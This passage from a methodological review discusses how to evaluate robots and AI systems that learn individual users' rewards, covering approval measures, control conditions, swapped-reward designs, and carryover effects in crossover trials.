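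Choices moved toward the points rule when the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no statistically significant effect, but each group had only nine people.

Rewards learned from people trained in the decision rule led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from untrained people. Training people in the points rule also made their answers fit that rule better, but the rewards learned from those answers did worse than those learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to how little such choices reveal about the reward. An algorithm can therefore get better at predicting someone's answers while its estimate of what they want gets worse, and a study that measured only the predictions would mistakenly show an improvement.

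People who had learned the points rule in the driving game still applied it in a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. Training in the decision rule did not carry over, possibly because calculating it had tired people out. If a home robot's questions teach people a way of judging, those people might also apply it to the next robot.

### What happens to approval

Most of these researchers did not measure endorsement. Aronson and Short asked people about their strategies, Hou and Eiben asked about workload, and Sagheb and colleagues asked whether the car was predictable and whether people had changed their driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected choices between example drives but did not ask anyone to rate the driving that the learned rewards produced.

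Koczy and colleagues measured acceptance of the robotic hand only after the last round. The average score was 5.48 out of 7, but without an earlier score we can't tell whether practice had raised it. They also asked which of the three versions was best. Of the 43 people who answered, 22 chose the version from their last round, 13 the second and 8 the first. If order didn't matter, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. People may have remembered the last version best, or liked it because by then they were good at using the hand. Either way, a study that always presents the newly trained robot last gives it an advantage.

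Nikolaidis and colleagues found that participants trusted the mutually adaptive robot more than the fixed one (p = 0.048), but found no significant difference in satisfaction, even though the fixed robot had made all of its partners give up their plan. This is weak evidence that giving up a plan doesn't reduce satisfaction, since the groups were small and participants interacted with the robot only by clicking buttons. Still, if satisfaction had been the only measure, a robot that ignored everyone's preference would have looked about as good as one that often followed it.

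When people carried the table with the robot repeatedly, trust in the robot rose among those who kept to their own plan and saw it switch to that plan. Trust among those who yielded started high and stayed about the same. People were more likely to yield if they began with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves. So when the people who accommodate a robot most also rate it highly, they may have thought highly of it before they accommodated it.

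The best record of approval changing over time comes from conversational AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one language model that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm, "relationship-seeking" versions joked, claimed to have feelings and shared details about themselves. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation. The researchers set each version's warmth in advance and did not change it during the study.

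In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by 0.19. The fall is an example of habituation, in which people respond less strongly to something as they encounter it repeatedly. The rise shows that people can also come to like something they didn't much like at first. A single-session study would have reported a lead almost three times as large as the one that remained after a month.

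Ratings of helpfulness followed a different pattern. People rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and the difference between the two did not change significantly over the month. But judgments of usefulness were not entirely stable. The researchers had also assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics, and helpfulness ratings for the personal conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to the political ones.

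Some participants had a version of the model that could draw on their earlier conversations. This memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. Among participants without the memory, those who had a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalized than those who had a relationship-avoiding version. A warm manner was enough to make people think the system knew them, and people could make the same mistake about a friendly robot.

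Different signs of endorsement can move in opposite directions. The warm versions became less engaging, but people grew sadder about ending conversations with them. Most of that increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. After the month, people who had used a warm version were also more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points on the same scale. 23% of participants came to like their version less while growing sadder to part from it. Researchers who treat continued use as approval will count these people as increasingly satisfied, while those who rely on ratings would conclude the reverse.

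Accommodation can therefore lower endorsement as well as raise it, so the practice term in the rating model can be negative. The term can also differ between two systems that people have used equally. From the first session to the twentieth, engagement ratings fell by about 3 points for the warm versions and rose by about 4 for the cold ones. So even if people get the same amount of practice with an own-reward robot and a control, subtracting one rating from the other may not cancel the effect of practice.

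## Control robots with a fixed reward or another person's style

How far a robot using a participant's own reward outperforms a control robot depends partly on how well the control's reward suits that participant. Researchers usually choose the control's reward themselves. A stricter control uses another participant's reward or style, and the rater isn't told whose it is. The best evidence on fixed rewards comes from a search game, and the best on other people's styles comes from driving simulators.

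### One learner and two controls

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), each participant played a soldier searching 40 sites in a town for gunmen. Before each search, a drone reported the chance that a gunman was inside. A software agent then recommended either sending in an armored robot first, which took about 15 seconds, or going straight in, in which case the soldier lost 5 points of health if a gunman was there. The researchers asked participants to finish quickly and keep the soldier healthy but let them decide how much each goal mattered, so participants pursued their own reward rather than an assigned one.

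The reward for any outcome is

R = −w × (health lost) − (1 − w) × (time lost),

so the agent has only one number to learn, the health weight w. Everyone played three missions, each with a different agent:

- The non-learner had a fixed w and assumed that the person shared it.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the person's w and used it to predict how much they would trust its advice and what they would do. It still based its recommendations on its own fixed w.
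- The adaptive learner estimated the person's w and adopted it.

The adaptive learner is an own-reward robot, and the other two are fixed-reward controls. The researchers varied the order of the agents and did not tell participants which one they were working with. After every site, participants used a slider to rate how much they trusted the agent's recommendations.

### Following advice out of trust

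None of the participants gave demonstrations. The agents learned from whether people followed their advice, which is awkward evidence, because people may follow advice that they would not have come up with themselves. Bhat and Shi's model allows for this. With probability t, which is the person's current trust, the person simply does what the agent recommends. Otherwise they decide for themselves, and choose the recommended action with probability q. The more reward that action promises under their own weight w, the higher q is. So

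P(follow) = t + (1 − t)q

P(refuse) = (1 − t)(1 − q).

After each site, the software updates the probability of every possible w as it would after a demonstration, except that it uses these two formulas. Its estimate is the average w.

Suppose the agent recommends going straight in. Deciding alone, a hurried person would go straight in 80% of the time and a cautious person 20%. If trust is 0.5, the hurried person follows the advice 90% of the time and the cautious person 60%. If both types are equally likely at first, seeing someone follow the advice raises the probability that they are hurried to only 60%. If trust is 0.9, it rises to only 52%. A refusal raises the probability that they are cautious to 80% in both cases, because the factor (1 − t), where t is trust, cancels.

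The calculation corrects for one kind of accommodation, deference to the robot, which would otherwise look like sharing its preferences. This correction depends on an accurate estimate of trust. If the software underestimates how much someone defers, it will wrongly treat their compliance with its advice as evidence of what they want. The method also assumes that people's preferences stay the same. In the University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), Bhat says the team wants to remove that assumption next.

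### A poor control makes a learner look good

Bhat and Shi ran the comparison twice. In the first experiment, with 30 people, the software started with an informed prior, a distribution of weights that it had estimated from earlier players of the game and that leaned toward saving health. In the second, with 24 people, it started with an uninformed prior, which treated every weight as equally plausible.

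| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed prior** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Advice followed (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uninformed prior** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
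| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uninformed prior, the adaptive agent scored clearly higher on trust, agreement and intended reliance, and participants found the work less frustrating. With the informed prior, it did not score higher on any of these measures, and participants were less willing to rely on it than on the non-learner (p = 0.012). Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment.

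Trust in the adaptive agent was fairly similar in both experiments (0.72 and 0.65), while trust in the non-learner fell from 0.73 to 0.42. The experiments had different participants, so small differences between them mean little, but the adaptive agent's lead in the second experiment seems to come mostly from the controls' low trust scores.

The controls' fixed weights probably explain this. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of 12 people with the uninformed prior, used the uniform starting distribution to set the fixed agents' weights too. That distribution has a mean of 0.5. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) also gave the fixed agent a weight of 0.5 in simulations of the game, so the 24-person experiment presumably used 0.5 as well. Bhat and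 Shi give no number for the experiment with the informed prior, but they say the prior accurately reflected what participants wanted, so the fixed weight was probably well above 0.5.

A weight of 0.5 sounds neutral, but in the simulation it makes the agent reckless. There, meeting a gunman unprotected costs 10 units of health, and sending the armored robot costs 10 units of time. If the chance of a gunman is d, going straight in has an expected cost of 10wd, while the armored robot costs 10(1 − w). The armored robot is therefore worth sending when

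d > (1 − w)/w.

With a weight of 0.5, the right-hand side is 1, so the agent never gains by recommending the armored robot, however dangerous the site looks. With a weight of 0.7, the agent should recommend the armored robot when the chance of a gunman is above 43%. With a weight of 0.8, that threshold falls to 25%.

A person whose own weight is 0.8 will disagree with a 0.5 agent at every site where the chance is above 25%. They will disagree with a 0.7 agent only where the chance is between 25% and 43%, and such sites are uncommon because the simulated drone's reports cluster around 10% and 90%. An adaptive agent that learns this person's weight will therefore have a large lead over the 0.5 agent and almost none over the 0.7 agent, even though what it learned is equally correct in both comparisons.

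The adaptive agent's advantage also depends on the person and the task. In the simulation, people with weights below 0.5 trusted the fixed agent about as much as the adaptive one, because they wanted to go straight in anyway. A mismatch in weights reduced trust slightly when the chance of a gunman was 30% per site, and much more when it was 70%. The 24 people in the second experiment faced gunmen at 23 of the 40 sites.

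So the second experiment gives good evidence that people trust an agent more when its reward is closer to theirs, but much weaker evidence that the agent learned anything specific to each person. The participants were all students at one university, and most probably cared more about health than time. An agent could have gained most of its advantage by learning what they had in common. In the first experiment, a fixed agent based on earlier players did about as well as one that adapted to each person.

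Bhat and Shi could have tested this more directly. Before each mission, participants moved a slider to show how much they cared about health compared with time, and Bhat and Shi used the answers to calculate the performance score. They could also have compared the answers with the learned weights to see how accurate the inferred rewards were, and compared each person's three answers to see whether their preferences changed during the study.

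In the simulation, people who cared almost only about health ended up with little trust even in robots that had the same reward weights. The model assumes that people judge advice by how it turned out. When the armored robot enters an empty building, sending it looks like a waste of time in hindsight, even if it was the right decision by the person's own reward. If real users judge advice this way, a low rating is also only weak evidence that a robot has learned the wrong reward.

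### What the non-adaptive learner controls for

The adaptive agent gained its lead by acting on the person's estimated weights, and better prediction of when the person would trust and follow it explains little of that lead. Any agent that estimates the weights can make these better predictions and use them to choose recommendations. The non-adaptive learner did so too, but with the uninformed prior it scored 0.45 for trust, against 0.42 for the non-learner.

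The non-adaptive learner doesn't control for what people believe about the agent. Participants couldn't see it learn and its advice used a fixed weight, so they probably couldn't distinguish it from the non-learner. Only the adaptive agent's advice moved toward participants' choices during the mission, and anyone who noticed may have given it credit for learning. To control for that, researchers would need an agent whose advice also visibly changes, but toward a weight that isn't the participant's.

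People may also rate an agent lower when they notice it changing. Bhat and Shi suggest that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive agent in the first experiment because even small adjustments made it less predictable. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) reports a similar result for companion chatbots. Users were less satisfied with a chatbot that adapted its language to them without saying so than with one that never adapted, and they even found the adaptive one less personalized. Conversely, *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) describes a long-term experiment in which people felt that a robot had got to "know them", although it did not adapt to them.

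The search game offers a clue about who adjusted to whom. With the uninformed prior, people followed about seven more of the adaptive agent's recommendations than of either control's. This could mean the agent had adapted to them or they had given in to it. Bhat and colleagues think the agent adapted. Participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves, and they seem to have made similar choices whichever agent advised them. Similar choices would also explain why teams performed about equally well with all three agents.

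### A control that people can feel

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the learning arm and the control differed in both their rewards and how they responded to pushes. The control arm gave way like a spring when someone pushed it and then returned to its original path, so people had to keep pushing. The learning arm replanned the rest of the trip after a push. The researchers started both arms with a wrong objective, such as carrying the cup without keeping it upright. The control therefore had a bad reward throughout and was also visibly unresponsive.

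The survey could not separate these two faults. The learning arm had its large lead on the understanding score, which combined four statements, including "The robot learned from my corrections." Someone could agree with that because the arm had responded to them, even if it ended up with the wrong objective. The learning arm also scored higher for collaboration (4.80 out of 7 against 1.80), but people found the two arms about equally easy to anticipate (4.70 and 4.90).

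The same researchers ran a second experiment with more closely matched robots. Twelve people corrected two versions of the arm, both of which learned from pushes. One version updated all its weights after each push, while the other updated only the weight that the push seemed meant to correct. When the cup was both tilted and too high, the second version ended up with weights closer to the assigned ones. Because both versions learned, a difference in their ratings could not come simply from whether the arm learned.

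### Riding in a copy of your own driving

Driving researchers have also hidden from participants whose style a car is using. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove a simulated 9.6-mile route and, on a later date, rode through some of the same situations in four autonomous cars. One car repeated the student's own driving, without the student knowing, and another repeated a different student's. The other two used an aggressive style and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded.

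In pilot sessions, people had recognized their own driving from jerks caused by the simulator's touchy steering and stiff brakes. To prevent this, the researchers smoothed the recordings, changed the scenery and the other cars, and used only six of the original 14 situations, in a new order.

After each of four test drives, students rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own. Between 80% and 93%, depending on the drive, gave their highest preference rating to the style they thought was closest to their own. But between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style was theirs. Random guessing among four styles would be wrong 75% of the time, so the students did a little better than chance. Overall, they preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, although the difference was clear in only two of the four drives. In another drive,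 many students had driven more cautiously than the defensive car. One said of a recording of their own driving, "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably."

Liking a style and thinking it is one's own are linked, but either could cause the other. People may rate a car higher because they believe it drives like them, or they may like a car for other reasons and assume that they drive that well themselves. Researchers could test this by labeling styles as "yours" at random, so that some people ride in their own style with the label and some without it, and likewise for someone else's style. This would be a balanced placebo design, like the one in the lidocaine experiment.

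Basu and colleagues included the other student's style as a distractor but did not report whether people preferred their own style to it. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* that several later driving studies also mixed replays of people's own driving with replays of other participants' driving.

A recording reproduces someone's style only crudely, because it repeats what they did on one occasion. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to describe each person's driving with three numbers, which the researchers could change to make a car more or less aggressive. Twenty-four people drove on a simulated highway and then rode with four versions of their style: a copy, a more aggressive version, a more cautious version, and an equally aggressive version that differed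 in other ways, such as how close it came to the car in front. The copy reproduced people's speed with 93.6% accuracy and their number of lane changes with 81.0%.

Even so, more than 20% of participants preferred the aggressive version to the copy, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one. Conscientious people tended to favor the cautious version. As in the earlier study, people rated cars higher if they thought the cars drove like them, but the correlations were weak, from 0.16 for trust to 0.34 for perceived intelligence.

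The equally aggressive version could serve as a useful control because it keeps the trait that people are most likely to notice and changes the rest. If people preferred the copy of their own style to this version, the finer details of that style would matter to them. But Schrum and colleagues included it mainly to explore how the network worked, and they reported preferences only for the other versions.

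Haselberger and colleagues secretly recorded people's steering on a simulated country road, once in clear weather and once in rain. Participants thought the first drive was for getting to know the road. The software controlled the speed. In each kind of weather, 32 people rode with a replay of their own steering and with three preset styles: passive, rail and sporty. The researchers based the presets on measurements of other drivers, using the 15th percentile for passive, the average for rail (which kept to the center of the lane) and the 85th percentile for sporty. Average satisfaction was 8.3 out of 10 for passive, 7.9 for rail, 7.0 for the replay and 5.7 for sporty. The passive style's lead over the replay was statistically significant.

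At the end of the study, 18% of participants said they had clearly recognized the replay of their own driving, 59% said they had noticed some similarity, and 23% said they had noticed none. Participants also chose one of four descriptions right after each ride, and they picked "similar to mine" for 48% of the replays, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The replay seems less well hidden in these answers, so researchers can get quite different impressions of how well they have hidden a style depending on how they ask.

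The replay may have lost partly because the recorded driving was clumsy. The clear-weather recording came from people's first drive along that road, in a simulator that was new to many of them. The passive car also moved about 20 centimeters away from oncoming trucks, which the other preset styles hardly did. Haselberger and colleagues, however, cite several studies in which people preferred their own style.

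### Imitating people and giving them what they want

A car that copies someone's driving also copies their mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning can avoid copying some of them because it allows for imperfect demonstrations. If someone drifts toward the edge of the lane in a few curves but otherwise stays near the center, the software may infer that they want to stay near the center.

But people may also want a robot to act differently from how they deliberately act themselves. Passengers don't know when the driver is about to brake or turn, so someone who is comfortable driving two car lengths behind a truck may want four as a passenger. More demonstrations won't help, since the person will keep showing the robot how they like to drive. The same could happen with the kitchen arm. Someone who guides it by hand knows where the cup is going, and may bring it closer to their face than they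 would like the arm to bring it on its own.

This affects how we interpret a low rating for an own-reward robot. The software may have inferred the reward badly, or it may have correctly inferred what the person wants when they are in control. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people to choose between trips that the robot makes by itself. If those choices are consistent with each other but not with the reward inferred from demonstrations, the demonstrations are probably the problem. Basu and colleagues similarly conclude that learning how people want to be driven will require other kinds of input.

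### Swapping rewards between participants

A better control robot would run a reward inferred from another participant with the same software and procedure. This robot would be about as competent as the own-reward robot and would differ mainly in whom it had learned from. The researchers should also test each reward both with the participant it came from and as a control for another participant, because some people's demonstrations produce better robots than others'.

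Suppose Ana and Ben each teach a robot and then rate both robots. Ana is a more generous rater than Ben, which adds one point to both of her ratings. Her demonstrations were smoother, which adds one point to both people's ratings of the robot she taught. Each person also adds one point for the robot with their own reward.

| | Robot with Ana's reward | Robot with Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's rating | 6 | 4 |
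| Ben's rating | 4 | 4 |

Ana's own-reward robot leads by 2 points and Ben's by 0. The average lead is 1, which equals the value of having one's own reward. The result would have been 2 if the researchers had asked only Ana and 0 if they had asked only Ben.

Ana and Ben should also spend the same amount of time with both robots, in a random order, and both robots should appear to learn. Ana could demonstrate to each robot in turn. One would update its reward from her demonstrations. The other would ignore them and replay the changes that Ben's robot had gone through after the same number of demonstrations. Both robots would then start out clumsy and improve at a similar rate.

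The researchers should still ask people how much each robot learned from them. People's beliefs may matter more in some tasks than in others. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people who believed an AI was helping them with a pointing task expected to do better, but their ratings afterwards did not differ significantly. Kosch and colleagues had found that people's beliefs also affected their ratings after the task.

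The answers will be hard to interpret. If Ana's own-reward robot does exactly what she wants, she will probably guess that it learned from her, even if the researchers have successfully hidden everything else. Discarding everyone who guesses correctly would therefore remove the people whose robots had learned best. It would be safer to ask early on, before the two robots' behavior diverges, and again at the end.

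The swap also needs participants who want different things. If Ben's reward is nearly the same as Ana's, a small lead doesn't show whether the software learned either one correctly. This was probably the problem with Bhat and Shi's informed prior. Researchers could pair Ana with several people, some similar to her and some very different. If the inferred rewards are correct, the robot using Ana's own reward should have a larger lead over robots that behave less like it. Researchers should measure these differences in behavior, because similar reward weights can produce quite different trips.

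### Recent studies that come close

No robot study published by late 2026 appears to have all these features. In *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025), 60 people on a website compared two sets of choices for a robot that would feed them, including where to put the plate, which dip to use and whether the robot should talk. One set was personalized and the other was not. The labels "Option A" and "Option B" were assigned at random for each meal, so they didn't reveal which set was personalized. However, the control was an unpersonalized robot, and nobody was fed. Participants also described their ideal choices only after seeing both options, which may have influenced their answers.

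*Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (2025) is closer in that twelve people ordered sandwiches from a robot that had learned several users' orders, then tried to pick out their own from unlabeled orders. The experiment tested whether they could recognize their own order but not whether they preferred it. A study with swapped rewards could use a similar task to check what people believe.

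Researchers who personalize language models already swap users' data. *Less Is Personal* (2026) compares a model that has a user's own profile with models that have other people's. The strictest version replaces the user's own records with records from other users that are similar in content, so an advantage for the real profile can't come just from having relevant examples. The researchers rejected any record for which they could not find three close enough matches. Human judges, who did not know which output was which, answered separately whether each output did the task, whether it fit the user's style and which output they preferred overall. Robot researchers could ask the same three questions so that people don't mistake a competent robot for a personalized one.

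A swap can also show how much of an apparent benefit is unrelated to the individual. *UXBench Pro* (2026) tested how information about the user affected an evaluator's choices between personalized and ordinary chatbot replies. The evaluator preferred the ordinary reply in 62.5% of comparisons without the user's profile and in 54.8% with it. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this 7.7-percentage-point shift, so about 4.4 points depended on having the right profile and the other 3.3 came from having any profile at all.

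*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tested whether a language model could predict an individual's judgments from that person's data. In the control, the same model received the same number of examples from other people. With one example, the person's own data gave almost no advantage. The advantage grew with more examples, and for judgments of helpfulness it was positive for 20 of the 21 people. The study measured predictions, not approval, but a robot study could look for the same pattern. As Ana and Ben give more demonstrations, each should increasingly prefer their own robot to the other's. Practice and the belief that a robot is learning may also raise ratings over time, but with this control they should raise the ratings of both robots.

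## Crossover trials and washout periods

If Ana rates both her own robot and Ben's, she has to use one first, and what she learns from it may affect how she uses and rates the other. Researchers usually deal with this by running a crossover trial, in which each person uses both robots in random order. Half the participants use the own-reward robot (A) for two weeks and then the fixed-reward control (B) for two weeks, while the other half use B first. Everyone rates each robot at the end of its two weeks.

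A crossover trial removes differences between raters. If Ana generously rates both robots a point higher than other people would, that point disappears when researchers subtract one of her ratings from the other. If each participant used only one robot, a few extra generous raters in one group could make that group's robot look better. A crossover trial also needs only a quarter as many people for the same precision if the correlation between people's two ratings is 0.5, by the formulas in Koner (2024), *A scientific review on advances in statistical methods for crossover design*.

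However, people no longer meet both robots with the same history. Half meet B after two weeks with a robot that runs their own reward, and the other half meet B with no practice.

### How the first robot biases the comparison

The standard model, which Koner reviews, treats each rating as a sum. It includes an overall average μ, an effect of the period (π₁ or π₂), and an effect of the robot itself (τA or τB). Ratings in the second period also include carryover from the robot the person used before, λA or λB. Leaving out individual generosity and random noise, the average ratings are:

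| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | μ + π₁ + τA | μ + π₂ + τB + λA |
| B then A | μ + π₁ + τB | μ + π₂ + τA + λB |

λA appears in a rating of robot B because it is the amount by which having used A raises or lowers the rating of the next robot.

To find A's lead, researchers subtract each person's rating of B from their rating of A. The average differences are

A then B: (τA − τB) + (π₁ − π₂) − λA

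B then A: (τA − τB) − (π₁ − π₂) + λB.

Averaging the two lines cancels the period effects and leaves

estimated lead = (τA − τB) − (λA − λB)/2.

The estimated difference between robots A and B is wrong by half the difference between their carryovers, λA and λB. Suppose the robots are equally good, and anyone new to both would give either one a 5. During two weeks with A, people learn to reach for the cup when A usually presents it. B presents it a little later, so people who have just used A reach too early and give B a 4, which makes λA equal to −1. Using B first leaves no such habit, so λB is 0.

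In that case, people who start with robot A rate it one point higher than robot B, and people who start with B rate the two equally. A's average rating is therefore 0.5 points higher than B's, although neither robot is better.

Carryover can also hide a real lead. If A teaches people a skill that helps them with B too, λA might be +1, and a true lead of half a point would disappear from the estimate. Or if B is a clumsy control, it might make A look graceful by comparison when A comes second, so λB would be positive and would inflate A's estimated lead.

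### Why balancing the order isn't enough

Counterbalancing means giving equal numbers of people each order. Bhat and Shi did something similar with the three agents in their search game. Ho and Min (2025) show in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* that counterbalancing removes carryover only if the carryover is "simple", meaning that each condition affects the next one by the same average amount. For example, if using either robot first lowers the next rating by one point, all second-period ratings fall by one point, and this cancels like any other period effect.

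Ho and Min illustrate unequal carryover with a hypothetical opioid painkiller. People who take the drug first go into withdrawal and have severe pain during the placebo period, while people who take the placebo first are unaffected by it when they start the drug. In Ho and Min's story, a regulator concludes that the drug increases pain. The formula above would instead make the drug look more effective than it is, because it counts the withdrawal pain against the placebo.

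Own-reward and control robots probably also have unequal carryover, because people have to adjust to them differently. A robot that already suits someone may require little adjustment and so have little effect on how that person uses the next one. Or the person may come to rely on it so much that any other robot feels wrong. It is hard to predict which will happen.

Some researchers check for order effects by adding a period term to their statistical model. *Bridging the Awareness Gap* (2026) did so when comparing home robots that hid their internal state with ones that communicated it. The researchers concluded that order effects could not explain people's preference for the communicative version. But a period term captures only a general rise or fall between the first and second period. In the example with the early reaching, such a model would estimate a half-point drop in ratings in the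 second period and still give A a false lead of 0.5.

### A small study with a large order effect

*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) examined whether people go easier on a cute robot. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm trying to move a soft toy, and pressed one key to approve of its actions and another to disapprove. Each person judged four attempts by a version of the robot with large, low-set eyes and four by a version with small, high-set eyes, with no washout period between the two. For each version, half of the attempts went well.

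People gave the first robot they saw an average overall rating of 3.86 out of 5 and the second 3.35. Counterbalancing can cancel a general decline like this one, but a study that always showed the newly trained robot second would have put it at a half-point disadvantage. When Koczy and colleagues tested a wearable hand, the last version was the favorite, so researchers can't correct for order by assuming that its effect always runs in the same direction.

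The ratings of cuteness are more troubling, because the difference between the robots depended on the order:

| | Cute face | Plain face | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen first | 3.71 | 3.14 | 0.57 |
| Seen second | 4.29 | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Average | 4.00 | 2.79 | 1.21 |

Eggers and colleagues suggest that people used the first robot as a baseline, so the cute face looked cuter after the plain one and the plain face looked plainer after the cute one. By the crossover formula, the carryovers differ by 1.86 − 0.57 = 1.29 points. This makes the average difference in cuteness about 0.64 points (half of 1.29) larger than the difference among people who had seen only one robot. With about seven people in each order, chance could explain much of the pattern. If the pattern is real, contrast with the other robot produced more than half of the apparent difference in cuteness.

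A kitchen arm that passes too close could similarly make the next arm seem considerate. Carryover might also affect what a robot learns. People gave the cute robot 2.65 approvals for every disapproval and the plain one 1.71 (p = 0.061), and some algorithms would use such key presses as training data. If someone approves of a robot partly because the previous one was worse, the algorithm will overestimate how much they like the robot's behavior.

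### The test that made the problem worse

Medical statisticians once tried to detect carryover and then deal with it, using a method that Koner traces to a 1965 paper by Grizzle. Researchers first add up each person's two ratings. Everyone has rated both robots, so the average totals in the two groups should differ only because of carryover. In the example with the early reaching, the total is 9 for people who start with A and 10 for people who start with B. If the totals differ significantly, researchers discard the second period and compare the robots using only first-period ratings. Otherwise they use both periods. Totals vary a lot between generous and strict raters, so the test for carryover is weak, and researchers usually ran it at the 10% level instead of the standard 5%.

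The statistician Stephen Senn recalls in *Testing Times* that the drug company he joined in 1987 had software that automated the whole procedure. In 1989, Peter Freeman showed that the procedure produced far too many false positives.

Suppose there is no carryover and the two robots are equally good, but by chance most of the generous raters start with A. That group's total ratings across both periods are higher, which looks like carryover, so the researchers discard the second period. In the remaining ratings, A was rated mostly by generous people and B mostly by strict people, so A appears to be better. If the researchers had kept both periods, each person's generosity would have canceled out in the comparison between robots. The procedure therefore tends to remove a crossover trial's protection against differences between the groups when chance has made them unequal.

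Senn simulated 1,000 trials of 24 people each, with no carryover and no difference between treatments. A test at the 5% level should produce about 50 false positives, but the two-stage procedure produced 91. The carryover test was positive in 99 trials, and in 48 of those the first-period comparison then showed a false difference between treatments. Koner describes a correction, also by Senn, that requires the first-period comparison to be significant at the 0.5% level. This controls the false positives but makes real differences much harder to detect. More than 30 years after Freeman's paper, Senn reported in *Viewpoint* that some researchers were still using the original procedure.

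Survey researchers have recently taken up crossover designs too, and some use a carryover test to justify combining the two periods. Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that this test is usually less powerful than the first-period comparison of treatments. Their proof allows treatment effects and carryover to vary from person to person. It assumes that people who answer high in one period tend to answer high in the other, and that the difference between the two average carryovers is no larger than the treatment effect.

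In one example, 453 people gave their views on government spending, described once as "welfare" and once as "assistance to the poor". The first-period answers alone gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 points on a three-point scale, but the carryover test had the same chance only if the gap was 0.34 points. So a study large enough for a reliable carryover test is usually large enough to use the first period alone.

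Liu and Zhang also calculated how often the procedure's 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect in a study like that survey. It would do so 92% of the time with no carryover gap, but only 43% of the time with a gap of 0.19 points, because the test usually misses a gap that small. Recruiting more people and always combining the periods doesn't help, since the interval then narrows around the wrong value.

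They recommend asking how large the carryover gap would have to be to change the conclusion. If t is the estimated lead divided by its standard error, the lead stops being statistically significant once the gap reaches

2 × (1 − 1.96/t) × estimated lead.

If an own-reward robot leads by 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.2, the lead has a t statistic of 4. Uneven carryover that favored this robot by about 0.8 points would account for the whole lead, so researchers have to argue that carryover is unlikely to be that uneven.

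In eight survey-experiment papers that Liu and Zhang reanalyzed, the gap averaged 0.35 times the estimated effect, well below the average of 1.17 times needed to overturn the result. The gap may be a bigger problem in robot studies. In the study by Eggers and colleagues, the difference in cuteness had a t of 3.19, so a gap of 0.77 times the estimated difference would be enough to overturn the result, and the observed gap was 1.06 times. Two weeks of practice with a robot arm probably also have a larger carryover effect than a survey question does.

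### What a washout removes

Researchers can try to prevent carryover by adding a washout, which is a gap or neutral task between the two robots. In a drug trial, its length depends on how fast the body clears the drug. Penn State's *15.2*, a page from an online statistics course, gives five or more half-lives as an example. After five half-lives, about 3% of the drug is left. In a robot study, the washout might be two weeks in which people carry their own cups.

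Crossover trials work best when people return to their original condition between treatments. Penn State's *Lesson 15* recommends them for chronic, stable illnesses such as asthma, and for treatments that relieve symptoms without curing the patient. A cured patient would have no symptoms left for the next treatment to relieve. The lesson also mentions changes that no washout period will remove, such as liver damage from a drug or what people have learned from an educational test.

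Practice with a robot is more like the educational test than the asthma drug. The habit of reaching early may weaken over a few weeks, but someone who has learned that the arm never spills will still know it a month later. Someone who has come to like close, fast trips won't necessarily go back to liking wide ones when the robot is taken away.

Suppose that 0.6 of A's carryover of −1 comes from a habit that halves every week, and the other 0.4 comes from a lasting change in preference. With no washout, the false lead is 0.5. After five weeks it is 0.21, and even a longer washout won't bring it below 0.2. Researchers also don't know the half-life of a habit formed with a kitchen arm, so they would have to measure it.

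People may also change their surroundings or routines. Ho and Min give the example of people who take the diabetes drug Ozempic, feel better and begin to exercise. They may keep exercising after the drug has left their bodies, which affects their blood sugar in the next period. Similarly, a person who moved their chair for robot A may leave it there for robot B. Researchers can put the chair back but may not notice subtler changes.

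### What remains after an interaction ends

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) uses "residual human state" to mean the state a person is in after an interaction, compared with the state a different interaction would have left them in. It can include skills, judgment, biases and reliance on the machine, each of which may fade at its own rate or not at all. It can also depend on the order of the interactions, which is the concern in a crossover trial.

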